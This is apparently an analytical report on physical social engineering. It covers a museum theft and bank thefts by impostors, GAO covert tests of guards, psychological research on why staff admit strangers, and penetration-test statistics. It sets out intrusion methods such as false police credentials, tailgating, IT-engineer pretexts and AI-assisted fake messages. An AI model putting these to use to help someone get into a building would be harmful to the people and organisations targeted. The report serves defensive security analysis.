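Another possible explanation is that the guard, Abath, was an accomplice. WGBH's *Who Let Their Guard Down* (2015) reports that he had let somebody into the museum about 24 hours before the theft. Amore, the museum's security director, saw red flags in his conduct, but added that investigators should look hard at whoever opens the door in any such crime. Abath long denied any wrongdoing, and the theft remains unsolved. If he was telling the truth, a call to the police would have stopped the thieves. An accomplice would not have made that call, so the museum would have needed a door that one guard could not open alone.

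### The Barclays branch theft

On April 4, 2013, a man claiming to be an IT engineer walked into a Barclays branch in the Swiss Cottage district of London. He gained access by "falsely stating he was there to fix computers", according to the police statement in The Register (2013). He attached a device to a branch computer that let his accomplices control it over the internet. The Journal reports that the gang then worked from a nearby hotel, where it made 128 transfers worth £1,252,490 to a network of other accounts.

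The key decision was to let the man into the back office based on his own account. It is unclear from news reports who made that decision or whether anyone asked him for a work order. The branch could require staff to confirm a job with the bank's IT department, using a number from the bank's own directory, before anyone touches a computer. The IT department would have had no record of this visit. Having an employee stay with the man might have been less effective, because a clerk would expect an engineer to plug something into a computer.

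The deception also seems to have gone undetected until money went missing. Police found the device in a search after Barclays reported the loss. The gang stole £90,000 in a second attack on Barclays in July, according to Finextra's *Barclays cybercrime gang members convicted*. Police made arrests when the gang turned to a Santander branch in September. Nine members received sentences totalling 24 years and nine months, according to the Journal.

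As with the museum, prosecutors suspected inside help. They charged a Barclays employee with being the gang's inside man, but the court found him not guilty. Action Fraud's *Bank clerk jailed for attempted £1 million scam* describes a similar crime with inside help at NatWest. A clerk took an unidentified man into an interview room at a branch in Staines, where the man connected the same kind of device to a computer. This was piggybacking, so the man needed no cover story for the clerk, and requiring the clerk to verify visitors would have been useless.

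### Recent cases and the use of AI

In June 2026, Philadelphia police were searching for a man accused of posing as a city water department worker to get into people's homes. Investigators believed he had stolen cash and jewelry from at least four older adults in three weeks, according to 6abc's *Fake PWD worker accused of scamming seniors out of thousands* (2026). The residents couldn't see the water department's schedule, so they would have had to call the department on a number they already had to learn whether it had sent anyone. A false contractor exploits the same lack of information at a reception desk, though a case involving private homes is limited evidence about guarded buildings.

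AI makes it easier to prepare a cover story. *The Shadow of Fraud* (2024), a survey of AI-powered social engineering, notes that detailed online profiles let attackers tailor a pretext to the target without raising suspicion. The survey is about attackers who want information, but the same preparation would help someone who wants to get into a building. A language model can gather public facts about a company and turn them into a plausible story in minutes, while an intruder once had to do this research by hand. Knowing the name of a manager, a project or a supplier is therefore even weaker evidence that the rest of a visitor's story is true.

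A synthetic voice could also answer the phone number on a visitor's paperwork and confirm the story, but a human accomplice could always do that. A fake message sent before the visit is a more serious problem. If it imitates a manager well enough, an employee may put the visitor in the appointment book. The receptionist will then have no reason to doubt the entry, because a real colleague made it in good faith. To catch the deception, the employee who makes the entry has to call the manager back on a number from the company directory before the visitor arrives.

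## How do guards and staff perform when investigators test them?

Guards and staff usually do badly when investigators test them, though the results depend on what the investigators try. The best public evidence comes from three sets of covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2000, GAO agents posed as police officers and got into all 21 sites they tried. In 2024, contract guards missed about half the prohibited items in investigators' bags. In 2025, staff at veterans' hospitals and clinics missed every weapon and rarely confronted an investigator who openly broke the rules.

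Guards who accept a false police badge have failed to detect pretexting, and staff who ignore a stranger in a staff area have failed to challenge them. Both mistakes let intruders in by deception, while missing a knife matters mainly because of what a visitor could do once inside.

| Test | What counted as failure | Failures | Failure rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police identity, 2000 | Agents got into the site, on any visit | 21 of 21 sites | 100% | 85 to 100% |
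| False police identity, 2000 | Agents got into the site on the first attempt | 18 of 21 sites | 86% | 65 to 95% |
| Item in a bag, federal buildings, 2024 | Guards did not detect the item | 13 of 27 tests | 48% | 31 to 66% |
| Weapon in a bag, veterans' facilities, 2025 | Staff did not detect the weapon | 30 of 30 tests | 100% | 89 to 100% |
| Apparent drinker, veterans' facilities, 2025 | Staff did not confront the investigator | 25 of 26 tests | 96% | 81 to 99% |
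| Nonpublic areas, veterans' facilities, 2025 | Investigators got in | 8 of 16 facilities | 50% | 28 to 72% |

The intervals account only for the uncertainty from the small number of tests. GAO didn't choose the sites at random, so the rates can't be generalized to all federal buildings.

### False police officers at 21 sites

In 2000, a House subcommittee was worried about police badges sold online and asked GAO to find out whether impostors could use them to enter secure buildings. In *Security Breaches at Federal Agencies and Airports*, Hast (2000) describes the tests his office ran that April and May. The agents chose 19 federal sites for their symbolic importance or their role in national security, intelligence or criminal justice, and added two airports. All 21 sites screened visitors. The agents scouted some of them as members of the public and made phone calls under false pretenses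 to learn more.

The investigators arrived in teams of two or three, said they were armed law enforcement officers, named an agency and usually showed a badge and an identity card. Guards let them into all 21 sites, 18 on the first visit and three on the second, so 21 of 24 visits (88 percent) succeeded. Nobody challenged the credentials, although the identity cards didn't resemble those of any real agency.

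Some guards checked only one member of the team. One agent showed a badge, and the guard waved the other through. At one site, three agents arrived by car, and only the driver showed identification at the entrance.

Other guards enforced only the rules that apply to real police officers. At a historic site, a uniformed officer caught up with the agents and told them that local police had to lock up their guns, so they made an excuse and left. At one airport, a contract guard had the agents wait about 10 minutes for a police officer, who examined their credentials and then walked them around the metal detector. The extra check failed to expose them, apparently because the officer relied on the agents' own documents and didn't call the department they claimed to work for.

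The agents met little resistance inside. Only three sites required an escort, and at one the agents separated from their escort and walked around unchallenged for about 15 minutes. They reached the outside of the suite at 15 of the 16 sites that contained the office of a cabinet secretary or agency head, and got into all five suites they tried to enter. At one, they told a receptionist that they were former colleagues of the department head and received a tour. The receptionist probably assumed that the guards downstairs had already checked the agents' identities.

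### Were the guards following the rules?

Some guards were following instructions when they let the agents in. According to CBS News' *Federal Agencies Tighten Security*, a Pentagon spokesman said a badge had long been enough to get federal law enforcement officers into the building, though not state or local ones. The agents who entered the Pentagon had posed as federal officers, so that test measured this exemption at least as much as the guards' alertness.

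The exemption was probably not unique to the Pentagon. At the hearing on the tests, transcribed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Breaches of Security at Federal Agencies and Airports* (2000), Hast said that many guards had followed procedures and that the results did not show that the buildings' security was poor overall. Ronald Malfi, one of the agents, said that sites had to admit armed officers because officers need their guns for work. But the subcommittee's chairman, Bill McCollum, called the results a "system-wide breakdown" and blamed a culture in which guards wave through people they take for fellow officers.

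Hast's explanation fits the Pentagon better, but it doesn't fully excuse the sites. An exemption for police officers explains why the agents could skip the metal detector, but not why nobody confirmed that they were police officers, which the exemption depends on. Guards couldn't have confirmed this reliably by eye because, as Hast pointed out, every state, county and local jurisdiction issues its own credentials. A closer look might have exposed these agents' poor documents, and a call to the agency could have exposed even good forgeries.

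The testers' experience and appearance also contributed to the perfect score. Two of the agents had each spent more than 20 years in the Secret Service, and McCollum remarked that they looked like police officers. Hast thought an average member of the public would find the role difficult, but that a trained intelligence officer or terrorist could play it. The agents also left the White House out of the 21 sites, partly because they knew its security staff. Hast believed the method would have failed there.

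### What the agencies changed

The FBI announced new rules the day before the hearing. According to CBS News, it required outside officers to surrender their weapons unless they held a permanent building pass. It also told guards at the street entrance to verify each visitor's photo identification and which FBI employee the visitor had come to see. A guard who contacts that employee is using independent verification.

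In 2001, GAO asked 20 of the tested sites and 23 other federal agencies what they had changed. All 43 replied, according to GAO's *Responses of Federal Agencies and Airports We Surveyed About Access Security Improvements* (2001):

- 37 reported specific changes, including 19 of the 20 tested sites.
- Four, none of them among the tested sites, said their existing procedures were adequate.
- Two did not say clearly whether they had changed anything.

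Many of the 37 now let officers bring weapons in only on official business. Other officers must hand over their guns and be screened like any visitor. These changes make an impostor less dangerous but no easier to recognize, since someone who falsely claims to be an officer can also falsely claim to be on official business. Some agencies began escorting officers at all times, which limits what an impostor can do inside. Only two described a change aimed directly at false identities. Both were still developing a smart card that would electronically confirm that the holder was a law enforcement officer.

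GAO did not verify any of the changes the agencies said they had made, so it is unclear whether the agents would have failed a year later. Some officials privately doubted that the problem deserved much attention, telling CBS News that terrorists prefer cheap bombs and simple operations to the risk of getting past a building's security. That may be true of bombers, but spies and thieves often need to get inside. Malfi told the subcommittee that his team had been in the buildings long enough to plant listening devices.

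### Missing an object in a bag

In GAO's 2024 tests, investigators carried a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into federal buildings that are open to the public, such as those with Social Security offices. They packed the item in a bag among ordinary things like clothes and an umbrella, and used no false identity. The guards worked for contractors under the Federal Protective Service (FPS), which is responsible for protecting about 9,000 federal facilities.

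FPS's own tests gave a failure rate close to GAO's 48 percent. The service recorded 529 covert tests from fiscal years 2020 through 2023, and GAO judged 488 of the records good enough to count. Guards failed to detect the item in about half of those 488 tests. Because the two organizations ran their tests separately, GAO's result is unlikely to be due to chance or to a choice of unusually bad buildings.

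Guards may have improved since the Federal Protective Service (FPS) began its testing program, when guards found prohibited items in only 18 of 53 tests (34 percent), according to a 2010 GAO report. But not all FPS regions used items from a standard test kit until 2022, so the later tests may have been easier.

The same guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items over the four years. Screening catches a great deal, but we can't calculate a detection rate from this count because nobody knows how many items got through. Many visitors who carry pepper spray have probably forgotten about it, and may make less effort to hide it than an investigator would.

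The 2025 weapon tests were even harder to interpret. Investigators carried a multi-tool with a blade longer than the 2.5-inch federal limit into 30 medical facilities run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and nobody detected it. But according to GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), 28 of the facilities had no metal detector, which VA policy doesn't require, and another had one that wasn't in use. At the last facility, the detector went off, but nobody questioned or searched the investigator.

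The equipment worked but nobody responded, as with the unanswered exit alarms in the airport tests. Guards can also respond badly after finding a weapon. Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* (2024) describes an inspector general's report in which a guard told a visitor to leave a gun in a bush before coming in.

### Failing to stop a stranger

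Two other tests at the VA facilities come closer to measuring whether staff will challenge someone. In the first, an investigator sat in a waiting room for at least five minutes and drank, in plain view, from a bottle labeled as vodka, which VA rules generally forbid. Staff confronted the investigator in one of 26 tests. In eight tests, nearby VA police or guards did not notice or act, and in five, other nearby staff did not notice or act.

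However, the waiting room was open to the public, so the investigator was breaking a rule about alcohol but was allowed to be there. Staff who noticed may have taken the drinker for a patient in difficulty. VA trains its police to show "understanding and compassion" and to seek voluntary compliance, and one of their goals with veterans whose behavior is worrying is to connect them to treatment. None of this explains why staff did nothing for five minutes, but it means the 96 percent figure doesn't measure how often they would ignore an intruder.

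In the second test, investigators tried to get into nonpublic areas at 16 of the facilities. They succeeded at eight, reaching places such as staff offices, storage areas, treatment rooms and a lab for drawing blood. Locked doors kept them out at five. At two, staff stopped and questioned them after they had gone in. GAO doesn't fully account for the remaining facility, though it mentions one where an investigator reached staff areas but found other doors locked.

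Investigators got into a nonpublic area at eight to 11 facilities, and staff questioned them at two, or roughly one in five. The total is a range because it is unclear whether GAO counted those two, and the partly locked facility, among its eight successes. In the airport tests, staff who were present on the aircraft challenged investigators within three minutes 24 percent of the time. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the settings are very different and the hospital sample is tiny. Even so, both figures suggest that an intruder who gets past a door has a good chance of going unchallenged.

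The 50 percent entry rate is less informative because investigators made these attempts where they saw an opportunity, and presumably favored doors that looked easy. An intruder would do the same, so the result is useful evidence that many facilities had a weak point. It does not show that a stranger could get through half of all restricted doors in VA hospitals.

### The causes GAO found

GAO blamed the guards' poor results partly on FPS's failure to learn from its own tests. FPS attributed more than 80 percent of the cases GAO reviewed to the "human factor", which is too vague for a supervisor to know what to fix. GAO read the written accounts and found that some of these cases involved faulty equipment, a poorly conducted second search, or a guard who found the item but didn't notify anyone. FPS had also recorded similar outcomes as a pass in one case and a fail in another.

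Poor records led to haphazard retraining. After guards missed improvised explosive devices in tests by the Federal Protective Service (FPS), some received training in detecting explosives, others practiced screening sensitive areas of the body, and some had to repeat the entire screening course. FPS let the guard companies choose the retraining until August 2023, when it began approving their plans for correcting failures. The Government Accountability Office's data end too soon after the change to show whether it helped.

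It is also hard to tell whether untrained guards missed the item more often, because FPS could not use its computer system to determine which guards were on duty during GAO's covert tests or what qualifications they had. FPS had built the system to verify that a qualified guard was at every post, but it failed 782 of 1,487 tasks in an April 2022 assessment. FPS said it had since fixed most of the problems but did not give GAO documents to prove it.

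GAO recommended better test records, training matched to the cause of each failure, regular analysis of the results, and a decision on whether to replace the computer system. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FPS, agreed to all four. The House bill on covert testing targets the same weaknesses in the data.

Staffing is another possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. The Social Security Administration reported 510 office closures over three years for lack of guards, and the Internal Revenue Service reported heavier traffic at its remaining entrances when shortages closed others. A guard facing a longer line may search each bag less carefully. But FPS said that unfilled posts made up less than 1 percent of guard hours, and a guard was present each time a bag was missed in GAO's tests.

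VA had a more obvious shortage, with 19.5 percent of its police positions vacant in May 2025. According to Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren’t detecting knives or booze*, 58 percent of VA medical facilities reported a severe shortage of police officers that year. This could explain the nine drinking tests in which investigators saw no security staff, but not the eight in which police or guards were close by.

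VA also had trouble acting on weaknesses it already knew about. Its risk assessments from fiscal year 2023 through March 2025 identified 3,609 vulnerabilities at medical facilities, but VA did not record whether it would act on more than 80 percent of the resulting recommendations. It also hadn't measured how well its security measures performed. GAO had recommended in 2018 that VA align its policies with federal standards, and McNeil (2026), in *VA Medical Facility Security*, told Congress in June that VA still had not. That month VA gave GAO a plan that includes measuring how well its security performs by the end of June 2027. VA told Government Executive that it had also reclassified its police so they could earn more and had put them under a single office.

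### From hospitals to closed sites

Hospitals have to admit patients and relatives who arrive without appointments, and these visitors get lost, so an unfamiliar person near a treatment room is usually harmless. One VA manager worried that metal detectors would slow people down, and another that they would make the hospital less welcoming. Many of the buildings are about 80 years old, and some entrances have neither a guard nor a card reader. At a site that admits only employees and escorted visitors, such as an office or data center, a stranger alone in a corridor is much more suspicious. Staff there should find it easier to recognize an intruder, and the hospital figures probably understate how often they would challenge one.

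The hospital tests may also have been easier for staff in one respect, because GAO doesn't describe the investigators using a cover story to get into nonpublic areas. An intruder at a closed site would probably have one. The 2000 tests are more relevant to that kind of intruder, since the agents had to talk their way past guards at buildings that screened every visitor. But those tests are 26 years old, and the agents' assumed role got them special treatment that someone posing as a technician or new hire could not count on.

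In the hospital tests, locked doors stopped investigators at five facilities. Of the results there, this one carries over best to a closed site, because locked doors don't depend on anyone noticing a stranger or being willing to speak to one.

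## Why do employees let strangers in?

Employees let strangers in mostly because it is easier and less awkward than refusing, and because nearly everyone who follows them through a door has a right to be there. Researchers have proposed more specific explanations, including courtesy, the discomfort of refusing a request, deference to authority, workplace norms and the effort of following security rules. Most of these have some supporting evidence, but little of it comes from studies of secured doors. The best-known experiments took place on streets and campuses, and the interview studies were mostly about passwords and computer files.

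The right remedy depends on why employees let strangers in. An employee who holds the door out of habit may only need a reminder, but one who sees the risk and dreads the conversation needs a way to avoid it.

### Courtesy and shared effort

Santamaria and Rosenbaum argued in *Etiquette and Effort* (2011) that people hold doors to save effort as well as to be polite. In their account, the person at the door expects that the two of them will spend less effort in total if one holds it than if each opens it, and expects the follower to see it the same way.

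Suppose opening a heavy door takes three units of effort, and holding it open takes one unit per second. Holding it for someone one second behind takes one unit and saves that person three. Holding it for someone five seconds behind takes five units and still saves three, so letting the door close makes more sense. If two people are five seconds behind, holding the door is worthwhile again, because the same five units save them six in total.

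To test the idea, the two psychologists filmed a patio door at Penn State University's student union, according to Improbable Research (2011), a website about unusual science. The Guardian's *A question of etiquette* gives the sample as 148 people. The closer a follower was, the more likely the person in front was to hold the door. People also held it longer for two followers than for one, and followers sped up as they approached, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *More Reasons to Be Nice*. Shared effort explains both of these findings, because holding the door for a second follower saves more effort and a hurrying follower shortens the wait. A habit of holding the door for anyone within a certain distance could explain the effect of closeness, but not the other two findings.

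Ordinary politeness might also explain Santamaria and Rosenbaum's findings, since letting a door close on two people is ruder than letting it close on one. And because they observed people going about their day, those who arrived close together may also have been more likely to know each other. The study is therefore better evidence of when people hold doors than of why. *How Does the Effort Spent to Hold a Door Affect Verbal Thanks* (2015) tested whether followers gave more thanks or help in return when the holder made more effort. It extends the earlier study but doesn't replicate it.

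If Santamaria and Rosenbaum are right that people hold doors to save effort, employees should be more willing to hold a badge door than an ordinary one, because the follower is also spared finding a card, unless the security rule outweighs that saving. Their study can't show how often it does, because anyone could use the student union door and holding it broke no rule.

### The cost of saying no

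Courtesy explains why employees help strangers who haven't asked. When a stranger does ask, the employee also has to consider what it would be like to refuse. In three studies using a range of direct requests, Flynn and Lake found that people asking for help underestimated how many others would agree by as much as 50 percent (*If you need help, just ask*, 2008). If 60 in 100 strangers would agree, for example, someone who is that far off expects only 30.

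To find the cause, Flynn and Lake ran two more studies in which some participants took the perspective of the person asking and others that of the person who might help. This difference was enough to produce the error. A sixth study suggested that askers think about how much trouble the favor would be and overlook how uncomfortable it would be to refuse.

Later research supports the finding that people underestimate how often others will agree to a request, at least when they ask in person. Zhao and Epley report in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* that the effect appears reliably across experiments, with requests ranging from borrowing a phone to vandalizing a library book. The vandalism request is the closest of these to asking an employee to break a security rule, since the people who agreed had a good reason to refuse. But *Ask in Person* found that askers made the opposite error over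 email, overestimating how many strangers would agree. The asker's presence probably makes refusing harder, which helps an intruder at a front desk.

Daniel Newark and his co-authors suspected that people underestimate how likely someone who has refused them once is to agree to a later request. If so, an employee who refuses a stranger's first request may still agree to the next one.

This research is more relevant to pretexting than to tailgating, because a tailgater doesn't ask for anything. To stop one, an employee has to start a conversation without knowing whether the follower is an intruder or a new colleague. That seems harder than turning down a request, but Flynn and Lake didn't test it. They also measured how wrong the askers' predictions were, so a company can't use their figures to estimate what share of its employees would admit a stranger.

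### Uniforms and authority

In *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974), Bickman described an experiment in which a man dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard asked people in the street to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger or move away from a bus stop. People obeyed the guard more often than the civilian or the milkman. In a second experiment, which used the dime request again, the guard's influence didn't depend on whether he stayed to watch. People seem to have obeyed because they thought he had a right to give the order, rather than because they feared what he would do if they ignored it.

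The milkman is the most useful comparison for visitors at a reception desk. His uniform showed that he had a job, but it gave him no authority over people in the street. A courier's or technician's uniform may also do little to make employees obey, although it can still make a cover story more believable. The GAO agents who posed as police officers in 2000 had a role that carried both authority and credibility.

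Bickman's experiments are more than 50 years old, and later evidence on clothing is mixed. Damon's *Dressed to Influence*, a small student study, found that participants followed directions more accurately when the experimenter dressed casually. Possible reasons include changing dress norms and the anxiety that formal clothes might cause. In a more relevant test at the University of Twente, visitors asked employees for their office keys. Bullée's *Experimental social engineering*, a doctoral thesis from the group that also analyzed the 74 success stories, reports that authority had no effect on whether employees complied.

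The Twente experiment varied authority through the visitor's clothing, which is a weaker sign of authority than a guard's uniform. The cover story may also have given visitors all the authority they needed, because someone who says he works for the facilities department has an obvious reason to ask about keys. The result therefore doesn't contradict Bickman, but it suggests that an intruder with a plausible story gains little from dressing more formally.

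### What employees say about security rules

Angela Sasse, a computer scientist at University College London, and her colleagues have interviewed hundreds of employees about why they follow or break security rules. For *Transforming the "Weakest Link"*, Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich interviewed 17 people about passwords. People who followed the rules had a reputation for being "paranoid" or "pedantic", and some described themselves that way. Many saw sharing a password as a sign of trust, so refusing to share one implied that you didn't trust your colleagues, as did locking your screen before leaving your desk.

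*Fixing Security Together* (Kirlappos and Sasse, 2015) lists rules against tailgating, screen locking and the ban on sharing passwords as policies that ask employees to distrust their colleagues. Kirlappos's doctoral thesis, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2016), quotes an employee whose company had made a point of telling staff not to let people follow them through doors. The employee thought it would be "kind of impolite" to refuse, and added, "Human nature tends to be I'll hold the door for you."

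Kirlappos analyzed 200 interviews at two large companies, in which 94 percent of the employees described situations where a security rule kept them from showing trust in a colleague. In 85 percent of those cases, trust mattered more to them than the rule. Most of their examples involved passwords and files, but the employee who found it impolite to close the door faced the same choice.

Colleagues can also push each other toward security. The conference paper *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) drew on 118 of the thesis's interviews. Twenty of those employees said their colleagues' behavior encouraged them to follow the rules. One had a teammate who turned the display upside down on any computer left unlocked. Sasse and colleagues also found people who followed password rules they considered unnecessary, because they thought their professional reputation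 depended on it. In *Pretty Good Persuasion* (2001), Weirich and Sasse tried to build on such motives by developing appeals to persuade employees that secure behavior is in their own interest.

Following rules also takes time and effort. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two companies and concluded that people weigh the drawbacks of complying against the benefits. The "budget" is the limited amount of effort employees will put into security before they look for ways around it. Among the 118 employees in the later study, 47 said that following the rules slowed down their work, even though all 118 understood that the information they handled was important. Many had invented substitutes they considered safe enough, which Kirlappos and colleagues call "shadow security". One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted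 them afterward. At a badge door, the equivalent might be letting in anyone whose face seems familiar.

Much less time is lost at a door. If an employee in the example building uses the badge door six times a day and waits ten seconds each time for a follower to present a card, following the rule takes one minute a day. By contrast, one interviewee described a colleague who had borrowed other people's logins for about four months while waiting for access to the company's systems. At a door, embarrassment is the main deterrent. Employees also see little benefit in checking, since nearly every follower turns out to be a colleague.

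Threats of punishment do little to deter employees from letting strangers in if nobody carries them out. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) mentions a company that made any breach of its main security rules grounds for instant dismissal, but would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month to enforce this.

Kirlappos's publications draw largely on the same interviews at the same two companies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The employees volunteered to be interviewed, at least at the company where the 118 worked, so they may care more about security than their colleagues do.

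### Leaving it to somebody else

Some employees don't challenge strangers because they think somebody else has already done it. Kirlappos examined what employees said about strangers in the office in a random sample of 30 interviews from the first company. Five said they would challenge one. Nine saw no need because they thought anyone without permission to be there should already have been stopped at the entrance. Another three expected somebody else to catch an outsider.

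The employees relied on the front desk, just as the receptionist who gave GAO's agents a tour probably relied on the guards downstairs. This would explain their behavior even if they weren't being polite, fearful or lazy. Their reasoning is sound as long as the earlier check works. But an intruder who gets past the entrance becomes less suspicious to everyone inside, so a single mistake at the front desk can weaken every later check made by a person.

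Eight of the 30, however, thought the company's physical security was inadequate, and one remarked that it was "not hard to get into office". Another employee sometimes forgot the key to a desk drawer, and the facilities staff would open it without ever asking whose desk it was.

### The smart-lock experiment

If employees let strangers in partly to save themselves effort, they should cooperate more when a stranger offers to save them more effort. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Physical location of smart key activators* at the University of Twente, where employees had to reactivate their electronic office keys every day at a machine elsewhere in the building. Twenty-seven students visited 116 researchers and lecturers in their offices. Each student claimed to work for the facilities department, asked for the employee's key and offered to reactivate it, which would save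 the employee the trip.

Of the 116 employees visited, 68 handed over their key, which is 59 percent (95 percent confidence interval 50 to 67 percent).

The distance between employees' offices and the machine made no clear difference to whether they gave up their key. Those who did worked an average of 26.2 meters away, and those who refused worked 27.2 meters away. The number of floors in between had no significant effect either. Bullée and colleagues concluded that physical effort does not influence whether people hand over a key.

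That conclusion goes further than the data. The experiment shows only that employees with a long walk weren't obviously more likely to hand over the key than those with a short one. The results are compatible with an extra 20 meters of walking cutting the odds of handing it over by about 30 percent or raising them by about 37 percent, and the estimate for stairs is even less precise. Every visitor offered to run the errand, so the experiment can't show whether the offer itself helped.

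Employees who handed over their key said that the story seemed legitimate, that they wanted to help solve the problem, or that the locks were known to be troublesome. Those who refused said that they didn't know the visitor, that they could reactivate the key themselves, or that the key opened several doors. Nobody tried the key in the lock to see whether it had stopped working, or went with the visitor to the machine. People don't always know why they did something, but these explanations had little to do with walking, which suggests that a believable story and a wish to be helpful mattered more than saving a walk.

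Bullée and colleagues also suggest that the students improved with practice, citing a correlation of 0.905 between a student's number of attempts and success rate. However, their published figures for each student give 0.905 only as the correlation between attempts and the *number* of successes, which naturally rises with more attempts. The correlation with the success rate is about 0.09, so there is no sign that the students who made more attempts were more persuasive.

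### Secured doors and ordinary ones

None of these studies observed employees deciding whether to let someone through a secured door.

| Study | What the evidence consists of | Connection to a secured door |
|---|---|---|
| Santamaria and Rosenbaum | Film of people using a student union door | Same action, but no rule against it |
| Flynn and Lake | Responses to direct requests for help | None |
| Bickman | Responses to orders in the street | None |
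| Kirlappos | Employees' accounts of their own behavior | Some described secured doors, but nobody observed them |
| Bullée and colleagues | Employees' responses to requests for office keys | Real keys to locked offices, but no entry through a door |

Evidence from secured doors elsewhere, including the airport tests and the railway station's card records, shows that people got through but not what the employees in front of them were thinking. To find out why employees let strangers through, researchers would have to watch a badge door while varying one thing at a time, such as how closely the stranger follows or whether he asks for help.

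Until someone tests these explanations directly, the strength of each depends on how closely the situation studied resembles a guarded building. The findings on door holding probably apply well to piggybacking, because the physical situation is nearly identical. The discomfort of refusing is more relevant to a front desk, where a visitor makes a request in person. Authority has weaker support, since the closest test found no effect. The evidence that employees assume somebody else has checked comes from only a few interviews, but those employees were talking about strangers in their own building.

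### What people predict they would do

People are poor judges of how they would respond to an intruder. CREST describes a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands in which 3 percent said they would hand their office key to a stranger. In the Twente experiments, 59 percent of employees handed theirs over. None of the survey respondents said they would install software at the request of an unknown caller, but 40 percent of the employees who received such a call did so.

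The 116 employees are almost certainly the same people as in the smart-lock experiment, so the 59 percent does not independently confirm that result. Bullée's thesis reports 162 people in the office-key experiment, which is exactly the sum of 116 and the 46 who had been warned beforehand. The success rate also matches to two decimal places.

CREST attributes the gap partly to optimism bias, the belief that bad things are more likely to happen to other people. The wording of the survey may also have contributed. A question about giving a key to a "stranger" strongly suggests the right answer, whereas the Twente employees met someone who seemed to be from the facilities department and was trying to fix a problem. The survey respondents may have answered honestly about how they would treat a suspicious stranger, but failed to imagine one who didn't seem suspicious.

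At the first company in Kirlappos's thesis, employees' answers depended heavily on how they were asked. In a survey, 359 employees were asked what they would do if people without visitor badges were following others through a barrier into the main building. Sixty-one percent chose to confront them, and 34 percent chose to notify security. But only five of the 30 employees in the interview sample (17 percent) said they would challenge a stranger. The survey offered four answers, and the right one was easy to spot, while interviewees had to describe their behavior in their own words.

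Both figures are only predictions. In the covert tests at airports and veterans' hospitals, employees challenged investigators far less often than the survey answers suggest, although those workplaces differ too much from an energy company for a precise comparison.

Self-reported vigilance mostly measures whether employees know the rule. Employees at this company knew it, since fewer than 5 percent of those surveyed said they would assume that the people at the barrier had permission and carry on working. This suggests that ignorance wasn't the main problem. But a company that judges its defenses by such a survey will see its score improve as employees learn the expected answer, even if they never stop anyone at the door.

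## How far can penetration testers' success rates be trusted?

Penetration testers' published success rates are reasonable evidence that skilled teams often get into buildings, but poor evidence of how often a particular door or front desk will stop a stranger. Firms rarely say how many attempts a success rate is based on, and the firms that publish rates usually sell a remedy for the problem. Some academic and sponsored trials do state how many attempts were made, and report success rates from 50 to 91 percent. However, they measured success at stealing laptops and reading documents rather than at entering a building.

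### Two figures and their origins

KyberAccess, which sells visitor-management software, says in its article *How Social Engineers Walk Past Your Front Desk* that physical social engineering tests succeed more than 90 percent of the time on the first attempt. It credits the figure to a security firm, Social-Engineer LLC, but gives no link, date or number of tests. It is also unclear whether "first attempt" means the first door a team tried, its first day on site, or the first time a client hired it. Without Social-Engineer LLC's own account of the tests, nobody can check the figure, so it isn't a reliable basis for estimating a company's risk.

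In *Physical Security Pitfalls*, the testing firm Raxis reports an average success rate of 85 percent for its internal network tests, in which testers attack a client's computers from inside its network. The figure appears twice in an article about guards, badges and cameras, so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a rate of building entry, which Raxis doesn't give. Raxis argues that an intruder who reaches the network from inside the building will probably get much further. That is a good reason to protect the door, but it doesn't show how often intruders get through it.

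Other firms describe their results without numbers. In Dark Reading's *Preventing Outsiders From Becoming Insiders* (2010), the managing partner of Secure Network Technologies said the firm often has a tester walk in and claim to be a new employee, and that this "frequently works" at larger companies. "Frequently" could mean a third of the time or nearly always.

### What a single engagement can include

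A commercial engagement usually involves many attempts, often by different methods. *PenTales*, a series in which the security company Rapid7 recounts its testers' exploits, describes a test lasting several days at a pharmaceutical company. The tester followed employees into the building on two consecutive days and moved between floors the same way. The tester reached two laboratories through doors that didn't close or fit properly, and others by following staff. An attempt to crack employees' passwords failed. On the last day an employee finally stopped the tester, but accepted a false story about a wireless survey. The employee said he knew the tester worked there because of the badge, which was blank, like every badge at the company.

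Rapid7 could count this engagement as one success out of one, or it could count each goal separately and report several successes and one failure. Neither count would help the client judge its receptionists, because the tester doesn't describe dealing with any.

Testers may succeed without deceiving anyone. Triaxiom Security's *Our Physical Penetration Testing Methodology* lists copying badges and bypassing door hardware alongside tailgating, and Raxis also copies badges. If a receptionist turns a team away and the team later gets in with a copied badge, the engagement counts as a success even though the receptionist did everything right.

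Some clients limit testers to social engineering. In Black Hills Information Security's *Let's Get Physical Part 1; Defeating Wetware Access Controls*, a tester recalls one such job, which ruled out lockpicking and badge cloning. Success rates from these jobs would be better evidence about staff. They would probably be lower than rates from unrestricted jobs, so an average across both kinds depends on how many of each a firm did.

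### The effect of retries

Retries raise the success rate per engagement even if the building's defenses stay the same. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts per engagement | Chance of getting in if 20% of attempts succeed | Chance of getting in if 50% of attempts succeed |
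|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 75% |
| 3 | 49% | 88% |
| 5 | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 89% | 99.9% |

If a building stops four out of five attempts, a team that makes ten attempts will get in at least once about 89 percent of the time. Conversely, if a firm succeeds in 90 percent of its engagements and makes up to ten attempts in each, its success rate per attempt could be only about 21 percent.

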